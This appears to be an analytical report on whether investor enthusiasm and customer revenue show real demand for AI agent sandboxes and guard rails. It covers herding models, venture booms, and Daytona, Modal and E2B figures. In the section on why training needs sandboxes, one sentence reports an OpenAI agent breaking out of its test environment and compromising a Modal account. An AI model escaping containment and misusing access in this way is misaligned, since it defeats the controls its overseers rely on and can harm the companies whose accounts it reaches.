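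It is somewhat reassuring that FirstMark decided to lead again after months with a board member's view of the company. A board member sees the accounts, knows how fast the company spends its cash and can tell whether growth depends on two or three customers. The existing investors' $50 million is also more than the $31 million that Daytona had raised in total before the round. Investors who had lost confidence could have shown support with a smaller amount.

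The $1 billion valuation is weaker evidence than the cheque. An outsider who overpays for new shares loses the excess, but an existing owner gets some of it back, because at a higher price the company issues fewer new shares and the owner's old ones keep a larger part of the company. Venture firms also report the value of their holdings to their own investors, and a higher price in a new round makes the earlier investment look better. Insiders can have these incentives without acting in bad faith, but a price set mainly by them is a less reliable guide to what a stranger would pay.

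The round is not evidence that new investors had refused. Early investors often have a contractual right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage of the company, and an eager one may make an offer before the company has begun to look for others, as Felicis did with Runlayer's Series A. Burazin recalled that many of the investors he pitched asked why anyone needed Daytona when Amazon's cloud could do the same job, but investors often raise such doubts in pitches that succeed.

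A new lead investor who set a price after studying the accounts would be better evidence. Of the three largest rounds in the last quarter of 2026, only KERNEL's seems to have had one. Lightspeed led that round, and Dina names Accel and Y Combinator as the existing investors who joined. Accel led Modal's $750 million round, but it had first invested in Modal five months earlier.

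## What a crowd of investors can and cannot show

If twenty professional investors have put money into companies in one niche, that may be evidence of real demand, but its strength depends mostly on how many of them reached their own judgement.

### The value of twenty decisions

For this sum, demand is real if enough customers will go on paying for agent sandboxes or guard rails to support a business. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

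new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if demand is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

As a modest assumption, suppose an investor is 1.5 times as likely to back such a company when demand is real as when it isn't. Each independent investment then multiplies the odds that demand is real by 1.5, so twenty multiply them by about 3,300 (1.5^20). But if eighteen of the investors copied the first two, and would have done so whether or not demand was real, their decisions add no evidence and the odds rise only 2.25-fold. The table shows how the estimate changes for a sceptic who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that demand is real.

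| Investors who judged independently, out of 20 | The odds multiply by | The sceptic's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 10 | 58 | 94% |
| 20 | About 3,300 | 99.9% |

An outsider sees the same twenty announcements in every row of the table. Copying can move an investor down the table, but so can relying on the same sources as other investors. Investors who read the same market report or call the same three customers can all make the same mistake without knowing of each other's plans.

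The count also leaves out investors who declined. If a refusal is as informative as an investment, twenty independent refusals would cancel out twenty independent investments. Venture firms have historically funded only about 1% of the business plans they receive (Gompers and Lerner, 2003, *Short-Term America Revisited*). Many refusals must reflect a weak team or plan and have little to do with the niche, so they don't all count as evidence against it. Still, companies announce their funding rounds but not the investors who turned them down, so the public record is skewed toward investors who said yes.

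### How sensible people end up copying

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how rational people can end up ignoring their own information and copying others, which is called an information cascade. In the basic model, people decide one at a time, in a fixed order, whether to adopt something. Adopting it costs 1/2 and brings a gain of either 1 or 0, with equal probability. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that is correct with probability p, and errors are independent between people. Everyone sees what earlier people did but not their signals. A person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

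Suppose investors decide one at a time, each with a private hint about demand. The first invests if the hint is good, so the second can work out that hint from the decision. The second also invests if their own hint is good. If it is bad, the two hints cancel out and the second tosses a coin. If both invest, the third knows that the first hint was good and that the second probably was. One bad hint cannot outweigh them, so the third invests whatever their own hint. The fourth learns nothing new from that decision, so they are in the same position as the third and also invest, as does everyone after them. Two refusals at the start set off a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two investors disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third relies on their own hint, as the first did.

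The chance of a wrong herd follows from what one pair can do. Both investors have misleading hints with probability (1−p)². With probability p(1−p), the first hint misleads and the second doesn't, and half the time the coin then sends the second investor the wrong way too. A pair therefore starts a wrong herd with probability

(1−p)² + p(1−p)/2 = (1−p)(2−p)/2

The two decisions cancel out with probability p(1−p), and the next pair then faces the same chances. Dividing by the probability that a pair starts any herd at all, which is 1−p+p², gives

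chance that the herd is wrong = (1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)]

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to the ratio of 1.5 to 1 in the earlier sum, because 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. At that accuracy, a herd of a thousand investors settles on the wrong answer about 37% of the time, barely better than the 40% for one investor acting alone. The herd does so poorly because it wastes nearly all of its members' evidence. If just twenty investors shared their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong about 19% of the time.

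If each investor's private evidence is 60% accurate, a herd of any length is right 63.2% of the time. For an outsider, that makes the odds that the herd is right about 1.7 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 for two independent judgements that agree. The herd's odds are lower because the second investor may only have tossed a coin. The first two decisions start a herd 76% of the time, and the chance that none has begun after ten decisions is below 0.1%. If the private evidence is 80% accurate, the herd is wrong only 14% of the time, down from 36.8%.

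Since a cascade depends on so little evidence, a little more can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal weaker than one person's private hint can make people use their own hints again. A possible example comes from a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. A hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse.

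The model also shows why a famous early investor can be a problem. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else may sensibly follow, and the herd then reflects only one person's evidence.

Venture investing differs from this model partly because investors choose how much to put in and at what price, which reveals more than a yes or no. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) discusses two criticisms of the early models, that herds disappear once people can vary the size of their investment, and that they disappear once people can see market prices. It argues that neither criticism is devastating if the model also stops fixing the order in which people act. *Informational cascades in financial economics* (Romano) notes that one might expect prices to remove the tendency to herd, but that theorists have found ways for cascades to arise in financial markets anyway. Prices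 probably do less to correct herding in venture capital than on a stock exchange, because a private company gets a new price only when it sells shares, and an investor who thinks the price absurd can do little except stay away.

Investors also talk to one another, which the basic model rules out, and if they talked frankly, they would pool their evidence. But unlike people in the model, they rarely see all the refusals. So the 37% is not an estimate of how often venture investors are wrong about a niche. The model does show that a long line of investors can contain hardly more evidence than a short one. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) adds herding to a model of the whole economy, in which rational investors produce a boom and then a bust around a technology that turns out to be unproductive.

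### Careers and the next round

People in a cascade copy because they think the others know something. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue that managers may also imitate others to protect their reputations, even when they have substantial evidence of their own that they should do otherwise. They assume that able managers tend to see the same things, so employers take agreement with a colleague as a sign of ability and judge a manager more harshly for a mistake made alone than for one everyone made. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that, outside some degenerate cases, this kind of herding doesn't require that assumption.

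An investor who copies others in good faith will respond to new facts, but one who is protecting a career may have private doubts for a long time and act only when others do. A crowd with many investors of the second kind may be slow to correct itself. Venture partners have some reason to behave this way, since they must raise their next fund from pension funds and endowments, and missing the year's most popular niche can be harder to explain than losing money in it alongside everyone else.

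Investors also follow each other for a practical reason. A start-up usually needs several rounds of funding before it can cover its own costs, and the early investors seldom want to pay for all of them. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (2021) that early investors therefore have to predict which companies later investors will want to fund. An investor can sensibly back a sandbox company because other investors like sandboxes, without a firm view of customer demand. For a while the prediction is self-fulfilling, because a company with plenty of cash survives whether or not its product sells.

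Even within one round, investors' decisions often depend on each other. Gompers and Lerner note in their 2003 chapter that venture firms often invest only if another firm agrees the company is attractive. The second opinion should weed out some bad ideas, but it also means the investors can't be counted as independent judgments.

### Hot markets in the data

Good opportunities attract money and also raise prices, so it is hard to tell whether the money itself raises prices. *Money chasing deals* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) addressed this problem by looking at buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and endowments often put more money into buyout funds and venture funds at the same time. Venture money therefore tends to rise with buyout money, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of new start-ups.

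The data covered more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995. According to Janeway and colleagues, a doubling of the money committed to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%. These changes did not appear related to how the companies eventually fared. So part of any boom-time valuation reflects how much cash investors had to spend. Even a 20% increase would explain very little of Modal's 14-fold rise in 13 months. But the study measured money flowing into venture capital in general, and a rush into one niche could well raise prices there by more.

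Hot markets also change which companies get money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American start-ups from their first early-stage investment, made between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups that got their first money in the same quarter. Start-ups funded in a fairly busy quarter, at the 75th percentile, had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly quiet one, at the 25th. But among the companies that went public, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, in a sample where the median was $151 million. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

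The pattern looks more like a shift towards riskier bets than a drop in standards, because lower standards should have made the successes smaller too. It also holds when comparing the same investor's choices in hot and cold markets, so amateurs arriving late can't fully explain it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found an even larger effect when they used buyout money in the same way as the earlier study, which suggests that plentiful cash itself makes investors bolder. But only experienced investors, those with at least five investments in the previous two years, had the bigger successes. The others had more failures in hot markets without clearly larger wins.

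In the 2003 chapter, Gompers and Lerner instead estimated how many patents venture money produced across twenty manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. They found that its effect was about 15% weaker in the 1% of cases with the most venture money. Both findings can be true, because the best companies of a boom may be unusually inventive while many others duplicate each other's work. The chapter describes dozens of biotechnology companies pursuing similar approaches to the same disease in the early 1990s, and nine internet pet food suppliers a few years later.

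Both studies of booms measured investment activity across whole markets or broad industries, so neither gives a failure rate for agent security. A buyer should still expect more of the vendors funded in a crowded year to disappear, including some with good products.

### When demand was real and investors still lost

Hard disk drive makers in the early 1980s are a good test of whether real demand keeps investors safe. Personal computers needed storage, and drives were getting cheaper and better. According to Novel Investor's *Speculative Market Myopia*, analysts in 1979 expected sales to grow from $27 million in 1978 to $700 million in 1983, and a year later they raised the forecast to $1.1 billion. Gompers and Lerner's 2003 chapter puts actual 1983 sales at $1.3 billion, so the crowd was right about demand and, if anything, too cautious.

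Investors funded many disk drive makers to meet the demand. Novel Investor counts 43 that took venture money between 1977 and 1984, while the 2003 chapter counts 19 in the early 1980s, two thirds of them in 1982 and 1983. In mid-1983, the stock market valued twelve of the listed drive makers at $5.4 billion, about 54 times their combined earnings, and a quarter of those earnings was interest on cash. By the end of 1984, the twelve were worth $1.5 billion, down 72%.

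*Capital Market Myopia*, Stevenson and Sahlman's 1985 case study of the disk drive industry, argues that each investment made sense on its own but that together they were a recipe for disaster. An investor could assume that one drive maker would win a fifth of a booming market, and pay accordingly. If investors in twelve companies each do that, the assumed shares add up to 240%. The study's estimate of the whole industry's value, which Novel Investor calls generous, was roughly $5 billion, less than the market was paying for twelve of its companies. More than 70 companies competed at the peak.

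Competition then wiped out the profits. Each new company needed a new feature to stand out, the others had to match it, and research costs rose while prices fell. CNN Money (1985) reported "a blood bath of price cutting" and expected sales to grow 26% that year, after multiplying for several years. That would be excellent growth for most industries, but these companies had built their factories and sold their shares expecting far more.

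*Capital Market Excesses and Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) looked at the disk drive industry again fifteen years later. Storage was still needed and the disk drive was still a separate product, but only a handful of the start-ups had survived. Together with IBM, they dominated the world market. An investor who correctly judged in 1983 that demand was real could still have lost most of their money.

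An investor can easily apply the adding-up test elsewhere by listing the market share that each company's valuation seems to require, adding the shares, and checking whether they exceed the whole market. For agent sandboxes, the total should leave room for the cloud companies, which won't appear on the list because they have no funding rounds.

### The case for the crowd

Investors know things that outsiders don't, because before a round they can read the accounts, call customers and see how many of last year's buyers are still paying. Their judgements could therefore be much stronger evidence than 1.5 to 1. If private data made each judgement 80% accurate, one investment would multiply the odds that the demand is real by 4, and five independent investments would multiply them by about a thousand. The eighteen copiers would then hardly matter, provided that a few of the investors had checked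 for themselves.

A crowd of similar companies can also be a reasonable way to find out what customers want. Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 new products, from cars and lasers to penicillin. Typically, many companies entered, a standard design emerged, and most of the companies left. Most of these products are older than the modern venture capital industry, so a rush like this can start without venture capitalists. In agent sandboxes, nobody yet knows whether customers will prefer microVMs or cheaper containers, or a rented machine or a tool on the laptop, and rival companies are testing each of these. This kind of search normally leads to crowding and then failures, so that pattern doesn't prove that investors were irrational.

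The behaviour of experienced investors supports the same view. In *Venture Capital Investment Cycles*, a study of venture investing from 1975 to 1998, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues found that the firms with the most experience in an industry increased their investment the most when the stock market turned favourable. According to Janeway and colleagues, those investments did not perform worse as a result. If hot sectors attracted mainly uninformed investors, the experienced firms should have held back.

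A few big successes can cover the losses from many failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite earlier research in which about half of venture-backed start-ups returned nothing, and about 10% of investments produced 85% of the returns. Sequoia Capital's $12.5 million stake in Google was worth $4 billion when the firm sold it. An investor who expects a success to return 50 times the stake breaks even on average with a 2% chance of success.

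This is a good defence of the investors, but it makes their decisions less useful to everyone else. Twenty investors could independently conclude that demand is probably not there and still invest because the possible gain is so large. They would then invest almost as readily when demand is absent as when it is real, which pushes the ratio of 1.5 down towards 1. Unlike an investor with thirty holdings, a buyer depends on one vendor, gets no share of the winner's gains, and has to move all its agents elsewhere if that vendor closes.

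### Features of a round that tell more

If investors follow one another as the cascade model describes, it makes sense to look for evidence a follower could not have copied. What follows is inferred from that model, because the hot-market studies did not compare different kinds of funding rounds.

A new outside lead investor, with no earlier stake to protect, is stronger evidence than several more investors joining the list. If such an investor is right 80% of the time, its decision counts as 4-to-1 evidence, more than twice as strong as that from a whole herd at 60% accuracy. Lightspeed, KERNEL's new lead, only partly qualifies, because it also has a stake in Raindrop and so already liked the field. Investors often treat a seed round as a cheap experiment and wait for its results before paying for more, so a later round led by a newcomer should reflect more evidence about customers than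 a first cheque does.

Disclosed revenue helps because everyone can use it, including people who distrust the investors. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how occasional public information affects a line of 1,000 people whose private signals are 75% accurate. Without public information, the herd settles on the right choice 81% of the time. With an average of ten public signals, each no more accurate than one person's private signal, it does so 98% of the time. But a revenue total needs to be broken down by product. Most of Modal's revenue, for instance, comes from products other than sandboxes. It also matters whether the customers are start-ups spending venture money, because they could stop paying in the same downturn that prevents the next funding round.

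Customers who invest have used the product and know what the alternatives cost, but it matters whether they bought the product or the shares first. A company that paid for a sandbox for a year and then bought shares has shown that it values the product. One that bought shares first may be a customer partly to help its own investment, and a large company's investment arm may only want to follow a new technology. In Daytona's case, the number of sandboxes that Qualcomm, Samsung and Okta pay for would be more informative than their names on the list of investors. A customer that owns no shares and renews at full price is better evidence still.

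## Finding out who pays and for what

Customers' spending is better evidence of demand than investors' enthusiasm, but some customers buy sandboxes for reasons other than protection. In *‘There will be a CPU crunch’* (Dina, 2026), Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin, says that about 70% of the company's revenue comes from post-training. These customers rent sandboxes for AI models to practise in, and would need most of them even if agents never deleted files by mistake or followed an outsider's instructions.

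### What customers use sandboxes for

Burazin compares the two main uses of Daytona's sandboxes to an agent's schooling and its later job. AI laboratories and data companies use them for the schooling, which is post-training. Other customers use them to run agents that act for people, often on long background tasks. These two categories are too broad for judging the demand for protection, because some customers in the second mainly want a convenient computer for their agents.

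| Purpose | Typical buyer | Main alternative | Would they buy if agents were harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training and evaluation | AI laboratories and the data companies that supply them | Machines they manage themselves | Yes, nearly as much |
| Running code inside an AI product | A company whose product gives each user an agent | Ordinary cloud machines | Partly, since the agents still need computers |
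| Developers' own agents | Programmers and small software teams | A laptop and free tools | Sometimes, to keep an agent running after the laptop closes |
| Mainly security | A company worried about stolen or deleted data | Giving agents less access, or not using them | No |

Security overlaps with the other purposes because it is a reason to buy, while the others are uses. For example, a company whose product runs code for thousands of strangers needs a computer for each user and isolation between users, and it pays for both on one invoice. Investors can roughly separate security from the other purposes by asking customers the question in the last column.

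Vendors' sales pitches are a poor guide to who pays and for what. Nexithon Technologies' *Daytona's $1B Bet* (2026), an analysis of Daytona's latest funding round, quotes Burazin promising that "one rule-breaking agent doesn't spill into company-wide chaos". He is pitching security, but Daytona gets most of its revenue from training.

### Why training uses so many sandboxes

Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the program might run the project's tests. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the same files, because edits left from an earlier attempt would change the task and may even reveal the answer.

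Suppose a lab picks 1,000 tasks and has the model try each one 50 times, to compare good attempts with bad ones. A single round then takes 50,000 sandboxes, perhaps for a few minutes each. The lab updates the model, discards the sandboxes and starts the next round. Evaluation works much the same way, except that the scores don't change the model.

In *Giving Agents Computers*, a Latent Space podcast interview from May 2026, Burazin says that use by agents at work peaks around noon and falls on weekends. Researchers' use, by contrast, jumps from nothing to their full allowance, stays there until the run ends, and drops back to nothing. They may start a run at midnight before going to bed.

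These buyers care about speed mainly because the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model may sit idle while they wait for sandboxes, which run on much cheaper ordinary processors. Burazin says Daytona can start 50,000 sandboxes in about 75 seconds, while some other services take 2,000 seconds. If a laboratory has 1,000 GPUs waiting, at $3 an hour each, the slow service wastes about $1,670 of GPU time per round and the fast one about $60. Nexithon Technologies puts Daytona's list price at about 16.5 cents an hour for a small machine, so running the 50,000 sandboxes for ten minutes each would cost $1,375. The laboratory would save money by choosing the fast service even at twice the price.

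The real saving is probably smaller, because a laboratory can give some GPUs other work while they wait. In a more modest comparison, Burazin told Dina that Daytona is at least 36% faster for these jobs than Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, which most teams start with. In both comparisons, the customer is paying to get more use out of expensive GPUs.

Training buyers need isolation too, but convenience seems to matter to them at least as much. Daytona's default sandbox is a Docker container with extra hardening. Burazin considers it as secure as a virtual machine, and says training customers like it because they can work with ordinary containers and start more containers inside it. Public comparisons of providers focus on performance. *What 100,000 concurrent sandboxes has taught us so far* (Snelling, 2026) describes a daily benchmark of start-up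 times and small bursts, and a planned test of how providers cope with 100,000 sandboxes at once.

Laboratories do face risks from the agents they test, though. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026, Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that an OpenAI agent had compromised a Modal account after breaking out of its test environment. Some of what laboratories spend on sandboxes therefore buys protection, and incidents like this one could increase that share.

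To train agents, a laboratory needs not only a sandbox but also an environment, meaning the tasks, the software to practise on and a way to score the results. Deeptune, which raised $43 million in March 2026, simulates the workplaces of accountants, lawyers and engineers. Bespoke Labs, which has raised $40 million, simulates whole companies, including their codebases, support tickets and email, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Major laboratories were reportedly considering spending more than $1 billion on such environments, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*. That spending isn't sandbox revenue, though the environments do need computers to run on.

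### Daytona's growth

Burazin told Kahn that Daytona's run rate rose 25-fold between January and September 2026, growing an average of 50.9% a month. A run rate is recent revenue, often from a single month, scaled up to a full year. Eight months of 50.9% growth multiply revenue by 1.509^8, or about 27, so the two figures roughly agree. Neither figure shows how much money came in, because a company that went from $40,000 to $1 million would also have grown 25-fold.

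Daytona has since published an amount, under the headline "1M to $100M Run Rate in 4 Quarters" on its official blog, *Dotfiles Insider*. If the run rate was $100 million in September, it was about $4 million in January. But Daytona had launched its sandboxes in late April 2025, and Outset Capital's *Daytona hit $3M ARR in 95 days. CEO Ivan Burazin explains how* reports that revenue reached $3 million a year just over three months later. Revenue would then have grown by only a third between about August and January, and 25-fold in the next eight months.

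Training customers are the most likely reason for such a break. By May, Burazin was telling Latent Space that reinforcement learning and evaluation had grown from nothing to about half of Daytona's usage within months. Daytona's February 2026 Series A announcement fits this account. It mentions a $1 million run rate and a doubling six weeks later, both from 2025, but no more recent milestones.

The dates leave some doubt. Daytona's *$1M ARR in 2 Months* places the first million around the end of June 2025, so four quarters later would be June 2026. If Daytona had reached $100 million by then and kept its average pace, its run rate would have been about $14 million in January and about $340 million by September, with a much smaller break in between. The October valuation would then have been only three times revenue, which seems too low for a company growing so fast. The first reading is therefore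 more plausible, but a founder or investor negotiating with Daytona should ask for the monthly figures.

Daytona's customers outside training also seem to have been spending more. Suppose training supplied 50% of revenue in May and 70% in September, and total revenue grew at its average pace, about fivefold over four months. Training revenue would then have grown about sevenfold, and all other revenue about threefold. The estimate is rough because the May figure measured usage, while the September figure measured revenue. Still, threefold growth in four months would be extraordinary for almost any other kind of business, so Daytona seems to be more than a training supplier with a few other customers.

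Nexithon Technologies adds a figure for customer loyalty, putting Daytona's monthly net revenue retention at about 135%. The usual definition is

net revenue retention = this month's revenue from last month's customers ÷ those customers' revenue last month

At 135%, existing customers would supply 35 of the 51 percentage points of monthly growth, and new customers the other 16. But Nexithon Technologies explains the figure by saying that customers from six months ago now spend nearly three times as much. A monthly figure of 135% would multiply their spending by about six over that period (1.35^6), and tripling it takes only about 120%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or use a different definition, so the 135% deserves little weight until Daytona publishes its own calculation.

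Even a correct net retention figure can hide many departures. If ten customers each spend $10,000 a month, and then nine leave while the tenth raises its monthly spending to $135,000, net retention is 135%. An investor should also ask how many customers stayed and how much of the increase came from the largest customer.

### Modal and E2B

Modal's sandbox business appears to be about three times the size of Daytona's. Modal told Stanciuc that its sandboxes bring in $300 million a year, out of a total of more than $1 billion. *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (Bernhardsson, 2026) lists a video company, several robotics companies and researchers looking for new drugs among Modal's customers. One AI product processed a trillion tokens, or pieces of text, on Modal in its first three days. These examples are signs of strong demand for computing, but they are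 very weak evidence of demand for sandboxes.

The $1 billion is also a run rate, so Modal has not earned that much in any year. Its chief executive, Bernhardsson, writes that the business has grown more than 15-fold in a year. A company that grows 15-fold at a steady pace and ends the year with a run rate of $1 billion takes in a little under $400 million that year.

The $300 million is the best figure for sandbox demand, but Modal hasn't said what customers use those sandboxes for. It advertises one product for coding agents, reinforcement learning and untrusted code, which covers most of the purposes in the table. Modal's training share could be close to Daytona's 70% or very different. Adding the two companies' customers would also count some twice, since Bernhardsson and Kahn both list Cognition, which makes a coding agent.

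E2B gave no revenue in its July 2025 funding announcement. It wrote that 88% of the Fortune 100, the hundred American companies with the largest revenues, had "signed up". It also described its product as "used by the vast majority" of them, which is a much stronger claim, because one engineer with a company email address is enough for a sign-up. The customers whose work E2B describes are AI companies such as Hugging Face, Manus and Genspark. None of these is in the Fortune 100, so they aren't evidence that large ordinary companies are paying to contain their agents.

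### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the evidence from weak to strong, by how much a customer has given up to produce it.

| Evidence | What the customer has given up | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A few seconds | Automated systems download the same software again and again |
| Sign-ups | An email address | One employee can stand for a whole company |
| Sandboxes started | Some engineering time | The count ignores how long each one ran and who paid |
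| Pilots | Staff time and perhaps a fee | The money may come from a budget for experiments |
| Paid use | Money | One large training run can look like lasting demand |
| Renewals | Money again, after some experience | Leaving may just be too much trouble that year |
| Use that continues after a price rise | More money for the same thing | The customer may need time to move |

Large sandbox counts are easy to overrate because revenue also depends on how long each sandbox runs. Burazin told Latent Space that Daytona's biggest customer starts about 850,000 a day. At the list price for a small machine, that would be worth roughly $850,000 a year if each one runs for a minute, $8.5 million for ten minutes, and $51 million for an hour. Snorkel, an AI data company, has started more than a million sandboxes on Daytona. At ten minutes each, a million would cost $27,500 at list price. Modal's total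 of close to 3 billion since 2023 is also hard to translate into revenue without knowing how long they ran.

Paid use is much stronger evidence of demand than free use, though start-ups spending venture money are less reliable customers than profitable companies. Some apparent customers may be using free credits, which Modal offers to start-ups.

Renewals are harder to observe in this business than in ordinary software because many customers have no annual contract. They pay by the second and can stop at any time. The closest substitute is to check how many of the customers who were paying a year ago still pay, and how much. This reveals little so far about customers who use sandboxes for training, since Daytona had almost none before 2026. But Daytona asks customers with sudden peaks in usage to commit to some capacity, and whether they renew those commitments will help show whether their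 demand lasts.

Daytona may start charging for network traffic, which would be the strongest kind of natural test of demand. In May, Daytona charged nothing for it, although Burazin said the traffic was a growing part of the company's own bill. If Daytona adds a charge and its customers stay, they value the service above its old price. If many move to a cheaper provider within weeks, they were buying ordinary computing at the lowest price they could find.

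### Dividing up $100 of revenue

Suppose $70 of every $100 comes from post-training, as at Daytona, and half of the remaining $30 comes from customers who buy mainly for security. Security then accounts for $15. The 70% is Burazin's figure, while the half is only an assumption. More generally,

security revenue per $100 = 100 × [(1 − t) × s + t × u]

where t is the share of revenue from training, s is the part of the other revenue that customers spend mainly for security, and u is the part of training revenue that they spend for security. The table sets u at zero.

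| Share from training | A quarter of the rest is for security | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12.50 | $25 | $37.50 |
| 70% | $7.50 | $15 | $22.50 |
| 90% | $2.50 | $5 | $7.50 |

The result is quite sensitive to u because training revenue is so large. If laboratories spend a tenth of their sandbox money on containing dangerous agents, which is plausible after the incident at Modal, security's share rises from $15 to $22 out of $100. Arguably, every company running agents for the public is also buying security, since it could not safely open for business without isolation. Counting that spending alone would raise the $15 to $30. Even with both changes, security would supply $37 out of $100.

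In the original example, the company would lose $35 if a slump among laboratories halved its training revenue, but only $15 if it lost every security customer. If training revenue instead doubled and nothing else changed, total revenue would rise by 70%, and readers of the announcement might wrongly conclude that companies are getting more worried about their agents.

If the same split holds for Daytona, $15 million of its $100 million annual run rate is for security. If Modal's sandbox customers were similar, which is a guess, they would add $45 million. A market of $60 million a year could support several small companies, but not dozens of venture-backed ones hoping to be worth a billion dollars each. The full market is larger, because this total excludes E2B, the large cloud companies and every guard-rail product.

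### Dependence on a few budgets

Daytona's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta, but Kahn doesn't say how much each of them spends. A lab may run its main training there, or one team may be trying it out. If one lab supplies a third of the training money in the $100 example, losing it would cost $23, more than all the security customers bring in.

Much of the other training revenue may depend indirectly on the same laboratories. Data companies such as Snorkel, Mercor and Surge AI also use Daytona, and such companies earn money by preparing data and tasks for model developers. If the laboratories cut back, their suppliers would probably need fewer sandboxes soon afterwards. A startup with ten such customers is therefore more exposed to a slump than one whose ten customers are in unrelated industries.

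Customers also seem to learn from each other. Burazin told Latent Space that when one customer asks for a feature, three to five others often ask for it in the same week. The interviewer, who has invested in both Daytona and E2B, suggested that they are all friends in the same group chat. Word of mouth helps explain how Daytona grew so fast with hardly any sales staff. Daytona could also lose customers this way if a few respected researchers decide that another provider is better.

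Sudden changes in demand are expensive for the provider because it must have enough machines for its busiest moments. In May, Daytona used 15% of its capacity on average and 90% at its peaks. Capacity commitments pass some of the cost on to customers, but if a large customer leaves, Daytona still has to pay for the machines. Nexithon Technologies notes that Daytona hasn't disclosed its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the training business makes money.

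Laboratories could also change their training budgets for reasons unrelated to agent safety, such as finding methods that need fewer attempts, running short of cash, or building their own sandboxes. Spending could equally keep rising for years. Bespoke Labs is betting that agents need practice at jobs lasting hours or days, and a day-long attempt uses 144 times as much sandbox time as a ten-minute one. Training is a real source of demand, and a founder could build a good business on it. A safety funder has less reason to be pleased, because a sandbox a laboratory rents for training doesn't protect a company whose agent has access to its live database.

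Consumer products could eventually reduce the dependence on training. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Burazin says it has a computer behind every chat. He roughly estimates that serving 100 million users would take $2.8 billion worth of sandboxes, or $28 per user. That is 28 times Daytona's reported run rate, so a few such products could overturn the 70–30 split. But Burazin has an interest in a large number, and Meta could run those computers itself.

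### Revenue from guard rails

Daytona, Modal and E2B's figures give almost no evidence of whether companies will pay for guard rails. Guard-rail revenue should be easier to interpret in one respect, because a company that pays to block its agents' actions in live systems is clearly worried about what they might do. Revenue from monitoring products such as Raindrop's is harder to interpret, because these products also serve as quality control.

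An investor looking at a guard-rail company should ask how many customers let the product block actions and how many only let it record them. Blocking is a stronger commitment because a false alarm then interrupts somebody's work. The investor should also ask whether customers pay for the product separately or get it with other security software, and what share of their agents it covers. A customer that has connected two of its two hundred agents is still running a pilot, even if the contract calls it something else.

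Surveys of planned spending need similar care. A manager who expects to spend more on AI security may be thinking of new staff, an outside audit or an extra feature from an existing supplier. Stating an intention also doesn't commit the manager to buying anything, so it belongs near the bottom of the ranking, next to sign-ups. If twenty companies paid for a year to have a product block their agents' actions and then renewed, that would be better evidence of demand for protection than all the money Daytona earns from training.

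## Why people at risk may not buy, and why buyers may not be protected

Sales figures leave out people who face a real risk but buy nothing, and they include buyers whose purchase doesn't protect them. Developers who use coding agents are a useful test of the first problem, because many run an agent on a laptop that holds their own files and passwords, and free sandboxes are easy to find.

### Developers who go without

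Prasakis surveyed users online before building the SideKernel sandbox. Of the 80 people who answered, 68 used AI coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had used one and stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one. The 35 could give more than one reason for not using one.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 | 60.0% |
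| Did not know of any good options | 11 | 31.4% |
| Security benefit not worth the effort for their use | 9 | 25.7% |
| The agent's built-in sandboxing is enough | 7 | 20.0% |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 | 11.4% |

Only four people had looked at sandboxes and found them too difficult. An easier product would help those four, but not people who have never thought about the problem. Before selling anything, a founder would have to pay to persuade those people that they need a sandbox. The seven people who rely on their agent's own sandboxing may already have some protection, so the 51.5% probably overstates how many of these users were exposed.

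Difficulty mattered more among the 33 people who had tried a sandbox. Eight complained of having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, and eight had trouble with network connections. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Five found it confusing to manage several sandboxes, five found installation too hard, and four said the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven who had stopped said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

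Current users don't necessarily bring in revenue either. Twelve of the 26 used Docker Sandboxes, which is free, and seven used the open-source tool Nono. The questionnaire had no question about price, so it can't show what anyone would pay.

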